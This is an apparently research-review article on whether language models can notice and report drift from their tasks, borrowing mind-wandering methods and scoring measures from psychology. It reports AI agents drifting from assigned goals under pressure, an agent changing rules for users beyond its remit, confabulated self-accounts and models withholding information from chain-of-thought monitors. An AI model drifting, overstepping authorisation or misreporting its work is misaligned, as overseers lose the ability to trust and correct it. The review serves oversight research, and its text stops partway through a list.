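# Measuring whether language models can notice and report their own reasoning drift

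## What does it mean for a language model to drift and to notice it?

Reasoning drift is a failure in which a language model's reasoning moves away from the question or task it was given, without any instruction to change. For example, a model working on one equation may end up solving a different one. Goal drift is a form of reasoning drift in which an agent's actions come to serve a different objective from the assigned one. Agents are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a trading account, to pursue a goal over many steps. Researchers can often detect drift by comparing a model's work with its task, but this does not establish whether the model has any information about its own drift or whether its reports of drift can be trusted.

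Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested language model agents for goal drift by putting models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. In one version, they instructed the agents to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. The agents then received news of rival funds doing better and emails in which stakeholders argued for profit, though nobody ordered them to change their goal. They still moved part of their spending away from low-emission companies.

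Suppose one such agent drifts by starting to buy oil shares for their returns. It notices the drift if something in its computation registers that the purchases conflict with its instruction. It reports the drift if it writes that it has departed from the instruction, and corrects it if it sells the shares and returns to investing in low-emission companies. Each of these events can occur without the next. An agent can also return to its task without reporting the drift, or report drift that never happened.

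### How a model writes, and how researchers interfere

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the process again. That text includes the user's request, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the model's own earlier output. Once a model has drifted, the drift is therefore part of the text it continues from. If the text records twenty quarters of buying oil shares, the most likely continuation may be to buy them again in the next quarter.

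A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer transforms the data into more abstract representations. Activations are the numbers that these layers compute for a particular text. Activations from earlier tokens remain available while the model computes later ones, so the model has a record of both the earlier words and the internal states that produced them. An outside reader has only the words. If a model reports drift from the words alone, any careful reader could have made the same report.

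Activations can hold information that the text does not yet show. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the rhyming word "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. It usually helps with hard problems and gives readers something to inspect, but the model generates it token by token like any other text, so it is not a direct record of the activations. The same Anthropic research traced how the model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the 1. Psychologists call a fluent, sincere-sounding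 but false account of oneself a confabulation.

Researchers often cause drift deliberately so that they can study it under controlled conditions. One way is steering, which means adding a vector, a list of numbers associated with some concept, to a model's activations during a run. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while they steered it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. When researchers steer a model and then ask whether it noticed anything, they call the technique concept injection.

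Prefilling means placing text in the model's own turn so that it continues as if it had written it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used prefilling in the stock-trading simulation, where newer models took over from a weaker model that had traded for thirty steps and had already drifted. Prefilling is a useful check on steering because it changes what the model reads without directly disturbing its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues prefilled an unsteered Llama's answer with an off-topic opening, the model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. The visible text was evidently enough to trigger many of these corrections.

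A model notices drift only if it has an internal state that marks the mismatch between the task and its work, and that can influence what it writes next. A difference in activations is not enough, because any difference in the text produces one, so every drift would count as noticed.

### How the four events come apart

It is difficult to prove that a model has drifted without noticing, because it may notice and not report it. Arike and colleagues collected some suggestive evidence. At the end of runs that combined a change of goal with pressure from messages, they asked each agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named a goal out of line with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely drifted, never did. GPT-4o mini's answers described its conduct fairly well, but they were not reports of drift, because a report of drift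 has to compare the conduct with the original assignment.

There is better evidence that models can notice something without reporting it, although it concerns injected concepts, not drift. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the opening of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked the model whether anything had happened. By default, the model's most likely answer was "no", whether or not a concept had been injected. The researchers also converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities. In those layers, the probability of "yes" rose after an injection, then dropped in the last two or three layers before the output. The experiment does not show whether ordinary drift leaves a similar trace.

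Reporting drift without correcting it is easier to observe. Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B broke off and restarted in 7.4% of responses, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the restart improved on the first attempt in only 3.8% of responses, so about half of the announced corrections failed. Menon and colleagues saw something similar in models from 2025, several of which identified the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks but kept old holdings that the instructions required them to sell.

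The evidence for correcting without reporting is more contested, and it comes from studies of reasoning errors rather than drift. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found models reaching correct answers despite invalid written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also describes models that fix an error internally and never mention it. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent corrections that found none except in likely cases of contamination, where the model had probably seen the question during training. A model that remembers the answer doesn't need to repair its reasoning, so a right answer after a wrong step is weak evidence of correction. Silent recoveries from drift may still be common. The restart rates for Llama can't show whether they are, because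 the scoring counted only recoveries that the model stated.

### What counts as drift

Drift in this sense happens within a single run. People sometimes also use the word for differences between versions of a model. Developers alter models after release, often through further training, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so the same request may get a different answer in June than in March. The model could not discover this kind of drift from the text of the June run.

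An error is not drift if the model is still working on the assigned question. The unhelpful thoughts in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) include rambling, thoughts that address a different question, and thoughts that address the right question but get it wrong. Only the first two fit the definition of drift.

Legitimate refinement is harder to separate from drift, because good work on an open-ended task often changes direction. In *Position*, a paper on agent security, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the change is authorised. They give the example of a support agent that has to find out why one user cannot log in. Looking up that user's account flags widens the inquiry but still serves it. If the agent decides that the password policy is to blame and starts changing the rules for other users, it has adopted an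 objective that nobody approved.

An agent can also drift by carrying on as before, if its instructions no longer authorise what it is doing. In some runs of the trading simulation, the instructions set a temporary goal and told the agent to switch goals once it had met a certain condition. An agent that kept pursuing the temporary goal after that point had drifted.

Vague instructions also make it harder to tell what counts as drift. Menon and colleagues compared two prompts, only one of which stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including existing holdings. GPT-5-mini adhered consistently under the explicit prompt but often fell short of full adherence under the vaguer one. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear task, in which case the model arguably has no drift to report.

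### Why oversight depends on a model's own account

Several methods for supervising AI systems use what a model writes about its own work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested language models as monitors that read another model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In almost every setting, these monitors did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had relied on a hint, improved monitoring further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer to the follow-up and not its reasoning, which OpenAI took as a sign that the models were not forthcoming in their answers.

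OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents another method, which trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The model confesses in a second output that OpenAI rewards only for honesty, so admitting that it cheated doesn't reduce the reward it earned on the main task.

This arrangement addresses the motive to conceal. It does less for a model that has drifted without noticing, since that model can confess honestly and still report no drift. Long tasks make this more of a concern, because a model that forgets an instruction can't check its work against it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training on this ability improved it.

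### What the study of mind wandering offers

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people. Mind wandering occurs when a person's thoughts move away from the task at hand. Meta-awareness is explicit knowledge of what one is currently thinking about, including that one's mind has wandered. People's minds often wander without this awareness. For example, a reader can reach the bottom of a page while planning dinner, and only then realise that they took none of it in. Psychologists collect both the reports that people volunteer and the answers they give when interrupted, and compare these with other signs of inattention.

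The comparison with mind-wandering is useful because researchers in both fields study a state that is hard to observe and must decide how far to believe the subject's report of it. They can borrow the methods without assuming that models have experiences, or minds that could wander. For models, "noticing" is a more neutral word than "meta-awareness", which suggests a conscious subject. Unlike a person whose mind wanders, a drifting model often leaves a transcript that both it and the researcher can read.

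In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring, such as judging one's progress, and control, such as changing strategy in response. Noticing drift is a form of monitoring, and correcting it is a form of control. They also warn that research on language models has no agreed definition of metacognition and often applies the word to any revision of an output.

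### How to score a report

A report of drift is informative only if the model makes it more often when drift has occurred than when it has not. Suppose a model drifts in 100 runs and does not drift in another 100, and a researcher asks it after each run whether it drifted. If the model says "yes" after 80 of the runs with drift (hits) and 20 of the runs without drift (false alarms), its hit rate H is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate F is 0.2.

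Signal detection theory, a standard framework for such judgements, combines the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Since z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84, this model's d-prime is about 1.68. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not it drifted, catches more of the drifted runs (90 rather than 80). But its H and F are both 0.9, so its d-prime is 0 and its answers carry no information about drift.

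D-prime separates sensitivity from a general readiness to say "yes" or "no", which can change how a result is interpreted. With a plain question, the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, for a d-prime of roughly 0.13. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%, for a d-prime of about 2.15. That is higher than in the 80-and-20 example, even though the model still missed six injections in ten, because it so rarely said "yes" without an injection. When the false-alarm rate is this close to zero, however, a small change in it can shift d-prime noticeably. A rate of 2% would lower d-prime to 1.80.

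When models report drift as a degree of confidence instead of a "yes" or "no", as many reports do, researchers often use AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for counting a report as "yes" varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen run with drift receives a higher score than a randomly chosen run without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model rates its confidence that it drifted at 90, 70 and 40 in three runs with drift, and at 60, 30 and 20 in three runs without it. The run with drift has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

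Neither number shows why the reports differ. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) examined a model that appeared to detect injected concepts, and traced the whole effect to a shift towards "yes" on all yes-or-no questions. Such a shift raises the hit rate on runs with an injection but doesn't change the false-alarm rate on runs without one, so d-prime can be well above 0 even if the model notices nothing. To detect this shift, a researcher has to ask unrelated questions with known answers during the same injection.

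## How do psychologists test whether people notice that their minds have wandered?

To calculate d-prime or AUROC, a researcher has to know which runs contained drift. Psychologists usually don't know when a person's mind wandered, because they have no transcript of the person's thoughts, so they collect two kinds of report from the same people. A self-caught report is one that a person volunteers on noticing that their mind has wandered. A probe-caught report is an answer to a thought probe, a question that interrupts the task. When people regularly report wandering in response to probes that they had not volunteered, they were probably wandering without noticing it.

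The psychologist Jonathan Schooler developed much of the theory behind these methods. Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues (2011), in *Meta-awareness, perceptual decoupling and the wandering mind*, argue that people have meta-awareness only intermittently. A reader whose mind has wandered is still conscious of their thoughts, but until they take stock, they don't know that they have stopped following the text. Meta-awareness can also be partial. Garg, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia*, give the example of a driver who knows that they have been thinking about their partner but does not realise that the thoughts are sad. When people do notice, they often do so abruptly, which Chin and Schooler (2010), in *Meta-awareness*, compare to waking up.

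### Self-caught reports

In the self-caught method, the researcher first explains what counts as wandering. In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) told participants that "zoning out" meant realising that they had no idea what they had just read and had been thinking about something else. Participants then read a text and press a key whenever they catch themselves zoning out. Each press counts as an episode that reached meta-awareness.

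In *Mind-blanking*, Ward and Wegner (2013) split the report into two steps to reduce the delay between noticing a lapse and reporting it. Participants pressed one key as soon as they realised they had stopped attending to the text, then a second key to indicate whether their mind had wandered to another topic or had been blank, with no thoughts at all.

The number of key presses doesn't show how much wandering a person missed. Someone who presses twice in half an hour may have wandered twice and noticed both times, or wandered twenty times and noticed only two. A press also doesn't prove that noticing ended the episode. Schooler and colleagues point out that a noise, for example, might bring a reader back to the page. The reader might then realise their mind had been elsewhere and mistakenly feel they had caught it.

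### Probe-caught reports

A thought probe is a question, presented at an unpredictable time, about what a person was thinking just before it appeared. The person only needs to remember what they were thinking a second or two earlier, even if they hadn't noticed their mind wandering. Ward and Wegner's participants took about three seconds on average to read a probe, consider it and answer.

Because the probes come at random times, the proportion of "yes" answers estimates the share of time that people's minds wander. If a reader says "yes" to three of twelve probes, the best estimate is that their mind was wandering for about a quarter of the session, although twelve probes give only a rough figure for one person.

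When a probe asks someone whether their mind has wandered, a "yes" does not show whether they had already noticed. The question makes them check, so they have meta-awareness by the time they answer, even if they lacked it before. Researchers therefore need some record of whether the person had noticed before the probe.

### Combining the two methods

The combined design provides that record by giving people a key to press whenever they notice their minds wandering and also interrupting them at random to ask whether their minds were wandering. If a reader has not pressed the key but says, when interrupted, that their mind was wandering, this is evidence of wandering without meta-awareness, because they would probably have pressed the key if they had noticed.

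This design only detects wandering that the reader has not reported, and researchers infer that the reader has not noticed it. That inference can be wrong, because the reader may have noticed a moment earlier and been about to report it, or may have noticed and not bothered.

*Zoning out while reading* (Schooler, Reichle and Halpern, 2004) introduced this approach. Participants read for 45 minutes and pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out. In one condition, probes also interrupted them. When participants reported zoning out, the researchers asked whether they had already been aware of it. People often caught themselves, but they were also zoning out at other times when a probe interrupted them. They frequently said that they had been unaware of it, especially when they reported it in response to a probe.

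Published summaries of this study give slightly different figures. The 2011 review by Schooler and colleagues reports that readers caught themselves zoning out about four times per session and were zoning out at 15% of probes. Dean, in *How Much Do You 'Zone Out' While Reading?*, quotes the original chapter as reporting 5.4 self-catches and gives a zoning-out rate of about 13%. In both summaries, readers who were actively watching for lapses still missed some.

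Participants also described what they had been thinking about. According to the passage Dean quotes, 27% of the reports concerned school, 19% fantasies, 11% the participants themselves, and fewer than 3% the text, so people were unlikely to be labelling close engagement with the story as zoning out. In another 18% of reports, people said they had been thinking about nothing at all, which fits the definition of mind wandering less well.

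### The alcohol study

Sayette and colleagues used the combined design to test whether alcohol increases mind wandering and makes people worse at noticing it. They recruited 54 men who drank socially and randomly assigned half to drink vodka with cranberry juice, containing 0.82 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. The others drank flat tonic water with the same juice, from a glass smeared with vodka to make it smell alcoholic. To make both groups believe they had drunk alcohol, the researchers gave all the men a false blood-alcohol reading of about 0.046%. The true average in the alcohol group was 0.067% just before the reading task.

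Each man then had 30 minutes to read up to 34 pages of *War and Peace* on a computer. The men could press a key to report that they had been zoning out. The researchers also probed them with a tone and the question "Were you zoning out?" two to four minutes after the previous probe or self-caught report. The researchers excluded four men with very low comprehension scores, leaving 50.

| Average per person | Placebo | Alcohol |
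|---|---|---|
| Probes received | 6.80 | 6.60 |
| Share of probes answered "yes" | 12% | 25% |
| Probe-caught episodes | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Self-caught episodes | 1.48 | 1.24 |

The men who had drunk alcohol were mind-wandering at about twice as many probes as the placebo group, but they caught themselves no more often. Sayette and colleagues reasoned that if both groups were equally good at noticing, the drinkers' self-catches should have risen in proportion to their wandering. The unrounded probe rates differed by a factor of 2.09, and the placebo group averaged 1.48 self-catches per person, so the expected average for the drinkers was 1.48 × 2.09 = 3.09. Their observed average of 1.24 was significantly lower (p < 0.007).

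A researcher who looked only at the key presses would have concluded that alcohol had little effect on mind wandering, and one who used only the probes would have seen the extra wandering but not the participants' failure to notice it.

However, the expected figure of 3.09 is uncertain. The calculation treats the factor of 2.09 as exact, but that factor comes from a small number of probe-caught episodes, and the difference in probe rates was only modestly significant (p = 0.036). The calculation also assumes that twice as much time spent wandering means twice as many episodes. Alcohol might instead have made each episode last twice as long. Probes would then catch people wandering twice as often, while the number of episodes, and so the number of possible self-catches, stayed the same. That could still reflect poorer noticing, since people who take longer to notice have longer episodes, but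 the shortfall in self-catches would be smaller than the calculation suggests.

A later experiment described by Schooler and colleagues gives the finding some support. Smokers did the same reading task either while craving a cigarette or not. Craving more than tripled the rate at which probes caught their minds wandering. After adjusting for this increase, the researchers found that craving also made the smokers less likely to notice the wandering themselves.

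### What the ratio of self-caught to probe-caught episodes means

Researchers sometimes summarise results from the combined design by dividing the number of self-caught episodes by the number of probe-caught ones. Ward and Wegner list three published ratios for mind wandering during reading: 1.53 to 1, 1.70 to 1 and 1.95 to 1. The highest comes from the alcohol study and matches the figures for the placebo group alone (1.48 ÷ 0.76). The ratio for the men who drank alcohol was about 0.82 to 1.

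The ratio of self-caught to probe-caught episodes depends on how many probes the researcher uses, because a person can press the key at any moment, while a probe checks only the moment at which it appears. A ratio of 1.95 to 1 therefore doesn't show that people notice about two-thirds of their episodes. The placebo group received about seven probes each and answered "yes" to about 12% of them. With twice as many probes and the same rate of "yes" answers, the probes would have caught about 1.5 episodes per person instead of 0.76. The ratio would have fallen to about 1, even though the readers were no worse at noticing. In practice it might fall further, because some of the extra probes would interrupt episodes that people were about to catch themselves.

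Short episodes also push the ratio up, because a probe is less likely to land in one. If probes come three minutes apart on average, the chance that one lands in a ten-second episode is about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 3 for a one-minute episode. Ward and Wegner applied the combined design to mind-blanking, with the same two-to-four-minute interval, and found a ratio of 4.07 to 1. People may be better at noticing a blank mind than a wandering one, but Ward and Wegner acknowledge that blank episodes may just be shorter.

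Self-catches can also reduce the number of probes a person receives. In the alcohol study, each self-catch restarted the wait for the next probe. Sayette and colleagues warn that this could distort comparisons between groups that differ in self-catching, although self-catching was similar in their own groups. The share of probes answered "yes" is a safer measure of wandering than the raw count because it adjusts for the number of probes. Self-catches can't be adjusted in the same way because nobody knows how many episodes of wandering there were to catch.

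### Asking "were you aware of it?"

Psychologists can also separate noticed from unnoticed wandering by adding a second question to the probe, which asks people who say their mind was wandering whether they already knew it was. Psychologists call wandering with awareness "tuning out" and wandering without awareness "zoning out", although many earlier studies, including the alcohol study, used "zoning out" for both.

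Drescher, Van den Bussche and Desender (2018), in *Absence without leave or leave without absence*, used probes that distinguished between aware and unaware mind wandering. During a repetitive task, 63 young adults answered twelve probes by choosing between being fully focused, having an empty mind, wandering with awareness, and wandering that they had "just noticed" (unaware wandering). On average, participants chose aware wandering at 24% of probes, unaware wandering at 10% and an empty mind at 15%. By their own account, then, they were already aware of most of the wandering that the probes caught. This version of the task had no key for reporting wandering between probes, so participants could report even the wandering they knew about only when a probe appeared.

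The key press in a self-caught report marks the moment when a person notices that their mind has wandered. They may have been wandering unaware for a minute before that, so a self-caught report is not the same as tuning out. This is why Schooler, Reichle and Halpern asked about awareness after self-caught episodes too.

*Mind wandering in reading* (Trasmundi and Toro, 2023) describes a 2008 experiment by Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler in which reports of zoning out reliably predicted poor reading comprehension, while reports of tuning out did not. One possible reason is that people who know their attention is slipping can limit the damage, for instance by returning to the text when something important happens. A reader who has zoned out doesn't realize it, so they have no reason to return and miss the details they need to build a coherent picture of the story and draw inferences from it.

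Alternatively, awareness may do nothing to protect comprehension. Mild wandering may leave readers enough attention to follow the story and notice the lapse, while deep wandering prevents both. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The lack of a reliable link with tuning out also doesn't establish that tuning out is harmless, or that its effect differs from that of zoning out.

The result may also depend on how people read. Trasmundi and Toro note that the text appeared one word at a time, so participants who noticed a lapse could not go back and reread, as they could with an ordinary book. But when Ward and Wegner let people read at their own pace, those who caught themselves wandering more often still scored lower on comprehension, with correlations of about −0.4. Sayette and colleagues found no significant link between comprehension and either kind of report.

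### Evidence that does not depend on the report

All these methods rely on what people say about themselves. To check these reports, psychologists look for signs of mind-wandering in behaviour, most often with the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART). Digits appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. In the version that Drescher and colleagues used, a new digit appeared every two and a half seconds, and about one in nine was a 3. The task is easy but monotonous, so people fall into a rhythm of pressing and must pay attention to stop themselves when a 3 appears.

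Drescher and colleagues combined four signs of inattention in this task:

- pressing the key when a 3 appears
- failing to press it for other digits
- variable reaction times
- responses within a tenth of a second, which are too fast to be reactions to the digit

Researchers can then compare the responses just before an "off task" answer with those just before an "on task" answer. If people were answering probes at random, the two sets of responses should look alike. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Markers of Self-Caught and Probe-Caught Mind Wandering*, ran a combined version with a self-report key and 64 probes. Among the 37 people they analysed, those who reported more wandering of either kind were worse at holding back their response to the digit 3. Reaction times were longer around self-caught reports, but did not differ significantly between probes answered "off task"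 and "on task". The slower responses may partly reflect the time it took to notice the lapse and choose a different key.

Errors can also help test people's answers about whether they were aware of their minds wandering. *The lights are on but no one's home* (Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler, 2007) compared wandering with and without awareness in a task that required people to withhold responses. Schooler and colleagues note in their review that wandering without awareness, or zoning out, was more strongly associated with failures to withhold a response. People's answers about awareness are therefore somewhat informative, although they may partly reflect how deeply their minds had wandered.

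Psychologists can also check for mind-wandering by tracking people's eyes as they read. *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) tracked four students as they read all of *Sense and Sensibility*. This took about 15 hours, according to The American Scholar's *When the Mind Wanders, the Eyes Stay the Course*, and the students caught their minds wandering 22 times on average and said "yes" to 9% of probes. How long a reader's eyes rest on a word normally depends on properties of the word, such as how common it is. This dependence was weaker when the students' minds were wandering, which suggests that their eyes kept moving while they processed less of the text.

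Brain measures also suggest that people process a task less fully when their minds wander. In *Going AWOL in the Brain*, Smallwood, Beach and colleagues (2008) recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the SART and asked people at the end of each block whether they had been on task, tuned out or zoned out. The P3, a brain response that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after an event and reflects how fully a person processes it, was smaller when people had been off task.

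Schooler and colleagues also describe a brain-imaging study led by Kalina Christoff that added a question about awareness to the SART. The default network, a set of regions that often stays active when a person has no external task, was more active before reports of wandering and before errors. Wandering involved similar regions whether or not people were aware of it, but the activity was stronger when they were unaware. Some of these regions normally help people detect errors and monitor their own thoughts. Schooler and colleagues suggest that wandering may occupy the systems that people need to notice it. This would explain why people can easily report wandering when asked but often fail to notice it on their own. The imaging results are correlational, so they fit this idea but do not establish it.

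These markers partly depend on self-reports, because researchers usually identify them by comparing moments that people reported as on task with moments they reported as off task. They can also be wrong about a single moment, since people can mistakenly press at a 3 while paying attention or correctly hold back while daydreaming.

Errors are used to check participants' reports of mind wandering, but they can also prompt those reports. Drescher and colleagues suspected that some participants in their self-caught version noticed they had responded to a 3 by mistake, inferred that their minds must have wandered, and pressed the key to report it. Anyone watching the screen could have drawn the same conclusion, just as someone reading a model's transcript can often see that the model has left its task.

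## How far can people's reports of mind wandering be trusted?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain much of their own behaviour by inference, as an onlooker would. They reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed what people did or believed, and found that participants often couldn't identify the cause. Some didn't know that anything had changed. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, under conditions that moved those opinions towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as if they had always held it. A control group remembered their earlier opinions correctly.

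Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their own motives by applying general theories of cause and effect. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress and overlooked an overheated room or irregular hours. Such a theory can be right, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the person observed the cause. A stockbroker may accurately describe how he weighs the facts about a share, but Nisbett and Wilson suspected that his guess about how a colleague weighs them would predict his own decisions just as well.

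*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson's claim also concerns only the causes of behaviour. They accepted that a person "knows the focus of his attention at any given point in time", although they took this from an earlier list of things that people know privately and did not test it.

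If they were right, researchers studying mind wandering should ask people what they were thinking, not why. People can know the answer to "What was on your mind just before the tone?", but they will tend to answer "Why did your mind wander?" with a theory. "Did you let your mind wander on purpose?" has the same problem, though less obviously. Someone may decide to take a short mental break and still be daydreaming long after they meant to stop, so to answer they would have to reconstruct how the episode began.

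Descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, follows this principle closely. Participants wear an earpiece that beeps at unpredictable moments in daily life, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. They later review the notes with the researcher, who helps them separate what they experienced from what they inferred about it. With practice and feedback, they become better at describing the moment just before the beep.

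Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, compare ordinary thought probes with descriptive experience sampling. The timing is similar, but few probe studies let participants practise. In a well-known smartphone study, Killingsworth and Gilbert asked people how happy they were before asking about their thoughts, which gave them time to forget what they had been thinking. Kane and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the study found wandering at about 50% of probes, compared with 25–35% in similar studies. But researchers can rarely check reports from descriptive experience sampling against outside evidence.

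### How often the probes come

Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, tested whether the number of probes affects people's answers. They asked people online to press a key in time with a metronome that sounded 600 times, once every 1.3 seconds, and interrupted each person with 5 to 25 probes. Among the 101 people they analysed, those who received fewer probes reported more wandering. The fitted line predicted reports of wandering at 46% of probes spaced 30 seconds apart and at 79% of probes spaced three minutes apart. The second figure is less certain because the average gap in the study was only about 51 seconds.

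Longer gaps between probes might give people's minds more time to wander, or might only make people more willing to say "yes" when asked if their minds had wandered. Seli and colleagues favoured the second explanation. People's key presses usually become less regular when their minds wander, but they were no less regular in people who had longer gaps (r = −0.04).

That is a weak test. Reported wandering had a correlation of 0.26 with both gap length and irregular timing. If longer gaps affected timing only by increasing wandering, gap length and irregular timing should correlate at about 0.26 × 0.26, or 0.07. A sample of 101 people is too small to distinguish that from zero.

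Later studies conflict on whether more frequent probes reduce reported mind wandering. Robison and colleagues found no difference between probing people after 7% of trials and after 13%. Schubert, Frischkorn and Rummel (2019), in *The validity of the online thought-probing procedure of mind wandering*, compared 3% with 6% and found less reported mind wandering with the more frequent probes. Seli and colleagues probed after only about 1% to 4% of trials, so the effect may level off once probes are frequent, although the studies also used different tasks.

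Researchers therefore can't safely compare wandering rates between studies that used different probe rates. Comparisons within a study are safer if all groups receive probes equally often, as the drinkers and the placebo group did in the alcohol study. Schubert and colleagues also found that probe rate did not change how wandering related to other traits, such as working memory.

### How researchers word the question

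In a 2018 review, Weinstein identified nearly 70 ways researchers had used thought probes to measure mind wandering. Some of these differences affect what people report. Weinstein and colleagues found that people reported wandering at 34% of probes when asked whether they had been mind wandering, but at only 23% when asked whether they had been on task. A general tendency to answer "yes" would produce this gap, since "yes" means wandering in the first case and being on task in the second. Schubert and colleagues changed only the on-screen positions of "on-task" and "off-task" and found no effect.

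Reports also depend on the answers people are offered. Robison and colleagues found that people reported more mind wandering when the only options were "on task" and "off task" than when they had more options, such as thoughts about their own performance.

Evidence that instructions can make people more willing to admit to mind wandering is mixed. Farley (2019), in *Explaining Mind Wandering Reports*, gave participants examples of either the benefits or the costs of mind wandering. This affected their reports only in the first block of trials. Robison and colleagues found that describing mind wandering positively or negatively had no effect. Welhaf and Bugg, in *Positively framing mind wandering does not increase mind wandering in older adults*, tested whether older people report less mind wandering because they are reluctant to admit it. Describing it positively did not raise their reports.

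### Mistakes and expectations

Head and Helton (2018) argued that people use their mistakes as evidence that their minds wandered. Their participants did the SART, pressing a key for every digit except 3, while irrelevant words sometimes appeared between the digits. After the last 3, the researchers asked whether a word had just appeared, tested whether participants could recognise it, and then asked what they had been thinking about. Participants' answers about their thoughts were related to whether they had wrongly pressed the key at the last 3, but not to whether they remembered the word. Kane and colleagues consider this an unfair test, because the memory questions came between the thought and the report, and the researchers asked for only one report, without warning.

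Schubert and colleagues provided better evidence by probing people after trials that required a key press and after trials that required holding back. People don't know which kind of trial is coming, so their minds should wander equally often before each. But they reported more wandering after trials that required holding back, which suggests that the trial itself influenced the report. They also reported more wandering after failing to hold back than after succeeding, but this is harder to interpret because a wandering mind makes failure more likely.

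Farley manipulated the feedback people received on their performance. People who overestimated their performance and received feedback that matched their estimate reported being more focused, while those who underestimated it and received matching feedback reported being less focused. Because the groups depended partly on people's own estimates, the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

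Participants may also respond to demand characteristics, cues about what a researcher expects to find. Repeated questions about mind wandering could be such a cue. Zedelius and colleagues told some readers that an eye tracker would verify their answers, but these readers reported as much wandering as the others. Vinski and Watter gave half their participants a word task intended to prime honesty, and this group reported less wandering, which could mean the others had been exaggerating. Kane and colleagues doubt the result, partly because other researchers have failed to replicate the original honesty-priming effect. Both studies mainly tested whether people knowingly misreport. Someone who had sincerely come to believe that their mind wandered a lot would probably give the same answer with or without an eye tracker.

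### Thoughts that people cannot remember

People can completely forget something within one or two seconds, so even a well-timed probe may come too late. *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?* (Mathews, Bin Faiz and Brosowsky, 2024) examined whether people who say they were off task can remember what they were thinking about. If they can't, they may be relying on a feeling that they weren't paying attention.

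In the first experiment, 139 students did the SART with 24 probes. At each probe, they said whether they had been on task, off task with a memory of the thought, or off task without one. Half of them saw the digits in random order, and the others saw them in sequence, which made it easy to tell when a 3 was due.

| | Random order | Predictable order |
|---|---|---|
| On task | 57% | 46% |
| Off task, thought remembered | 24% | 35% |
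| Off task, thought not remembered | 18% | 19% |

More than a third of off-task reports in each group came without any memory of the thought. The easier task increased remembered wandering but did not significantly change the feeling of inattention. Only the feeling of inattention was significantly correlated with worse performance (r = −0.35, versus 0.14 for remembered wandering). These correlations combine the two groups. The group with the easier task performed better and remembered more wandering, which could hide a harmful effect of remembered thoughts. But a second experiment also linked poor performance only to the feeling of inattention.

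People's feeling that they were off task may reflect real lapses that leave no memory, including moments when the mind is blank. They may also infer that they were off task because they performed poorly. An "off task" answer does not distinguish these cases from a daydream the person remembers.

### Which probes held up best

Kane and colleagues tested 1,108 students at two American universities to find out which kind of probe gives the most trustworthy answers, and analysed data from 1,067 of them. Each student answered one of four kinds of probe:

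- "What" probes listed eight possible subjects of thought, including the task, performance on the task, everyday things, worries and daydreams.
- A second version of the "what" probes left out the option for thoughts about performance.
- "Why" probes asked whether students had been on task, off task on purpose, or off task unintentionally.
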